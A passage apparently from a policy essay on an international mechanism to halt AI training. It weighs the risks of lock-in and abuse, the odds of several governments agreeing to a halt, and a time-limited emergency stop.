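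They rate the risk of lock-in as "Mid" even for their preferred scenario. They argue that the alternatives are worse, since a country that won the race to superintelligence could impose a halt on everyone else by itself. A treaty with the same obligations for all its members would spread control more widely. This argument is persuasive if a race would otherwise end with one winner, but less so if power over AI would stay divided among several companies and countries.

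In the example, even a small chance of abuse could outweigh the benefit. With the unreliable alarm, the net gain for the official at 20% was 1.4 percentage points. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the other catastrophes, the machinery is not worth building when it raises the chance of tyranny by more than that.

Requiring several governments to agree would make the switch harder to abuse but also harder to use. Suppose each government would agree to a justified halt 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two governments would both agree 64% of the time, but five would all agree only about 33% of the time, which is below the 42% needed to make preparation worthwhile. Leaders who saw the same evidence would probably agree more often, but not if they disputed what the evidence meant.

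The switch could have different rules at different levels. For example, either the United States or China might be able to order an emergency stop that covered both countries and expired after 60 days unless more governments voted to extend it. The time limit would reduce the harm from a false alarm or a malicious order. But if alignment must work the first time, the time limit is also dangerous, because without an extension, training would resume whether or not anyone had learned how to make it safe.
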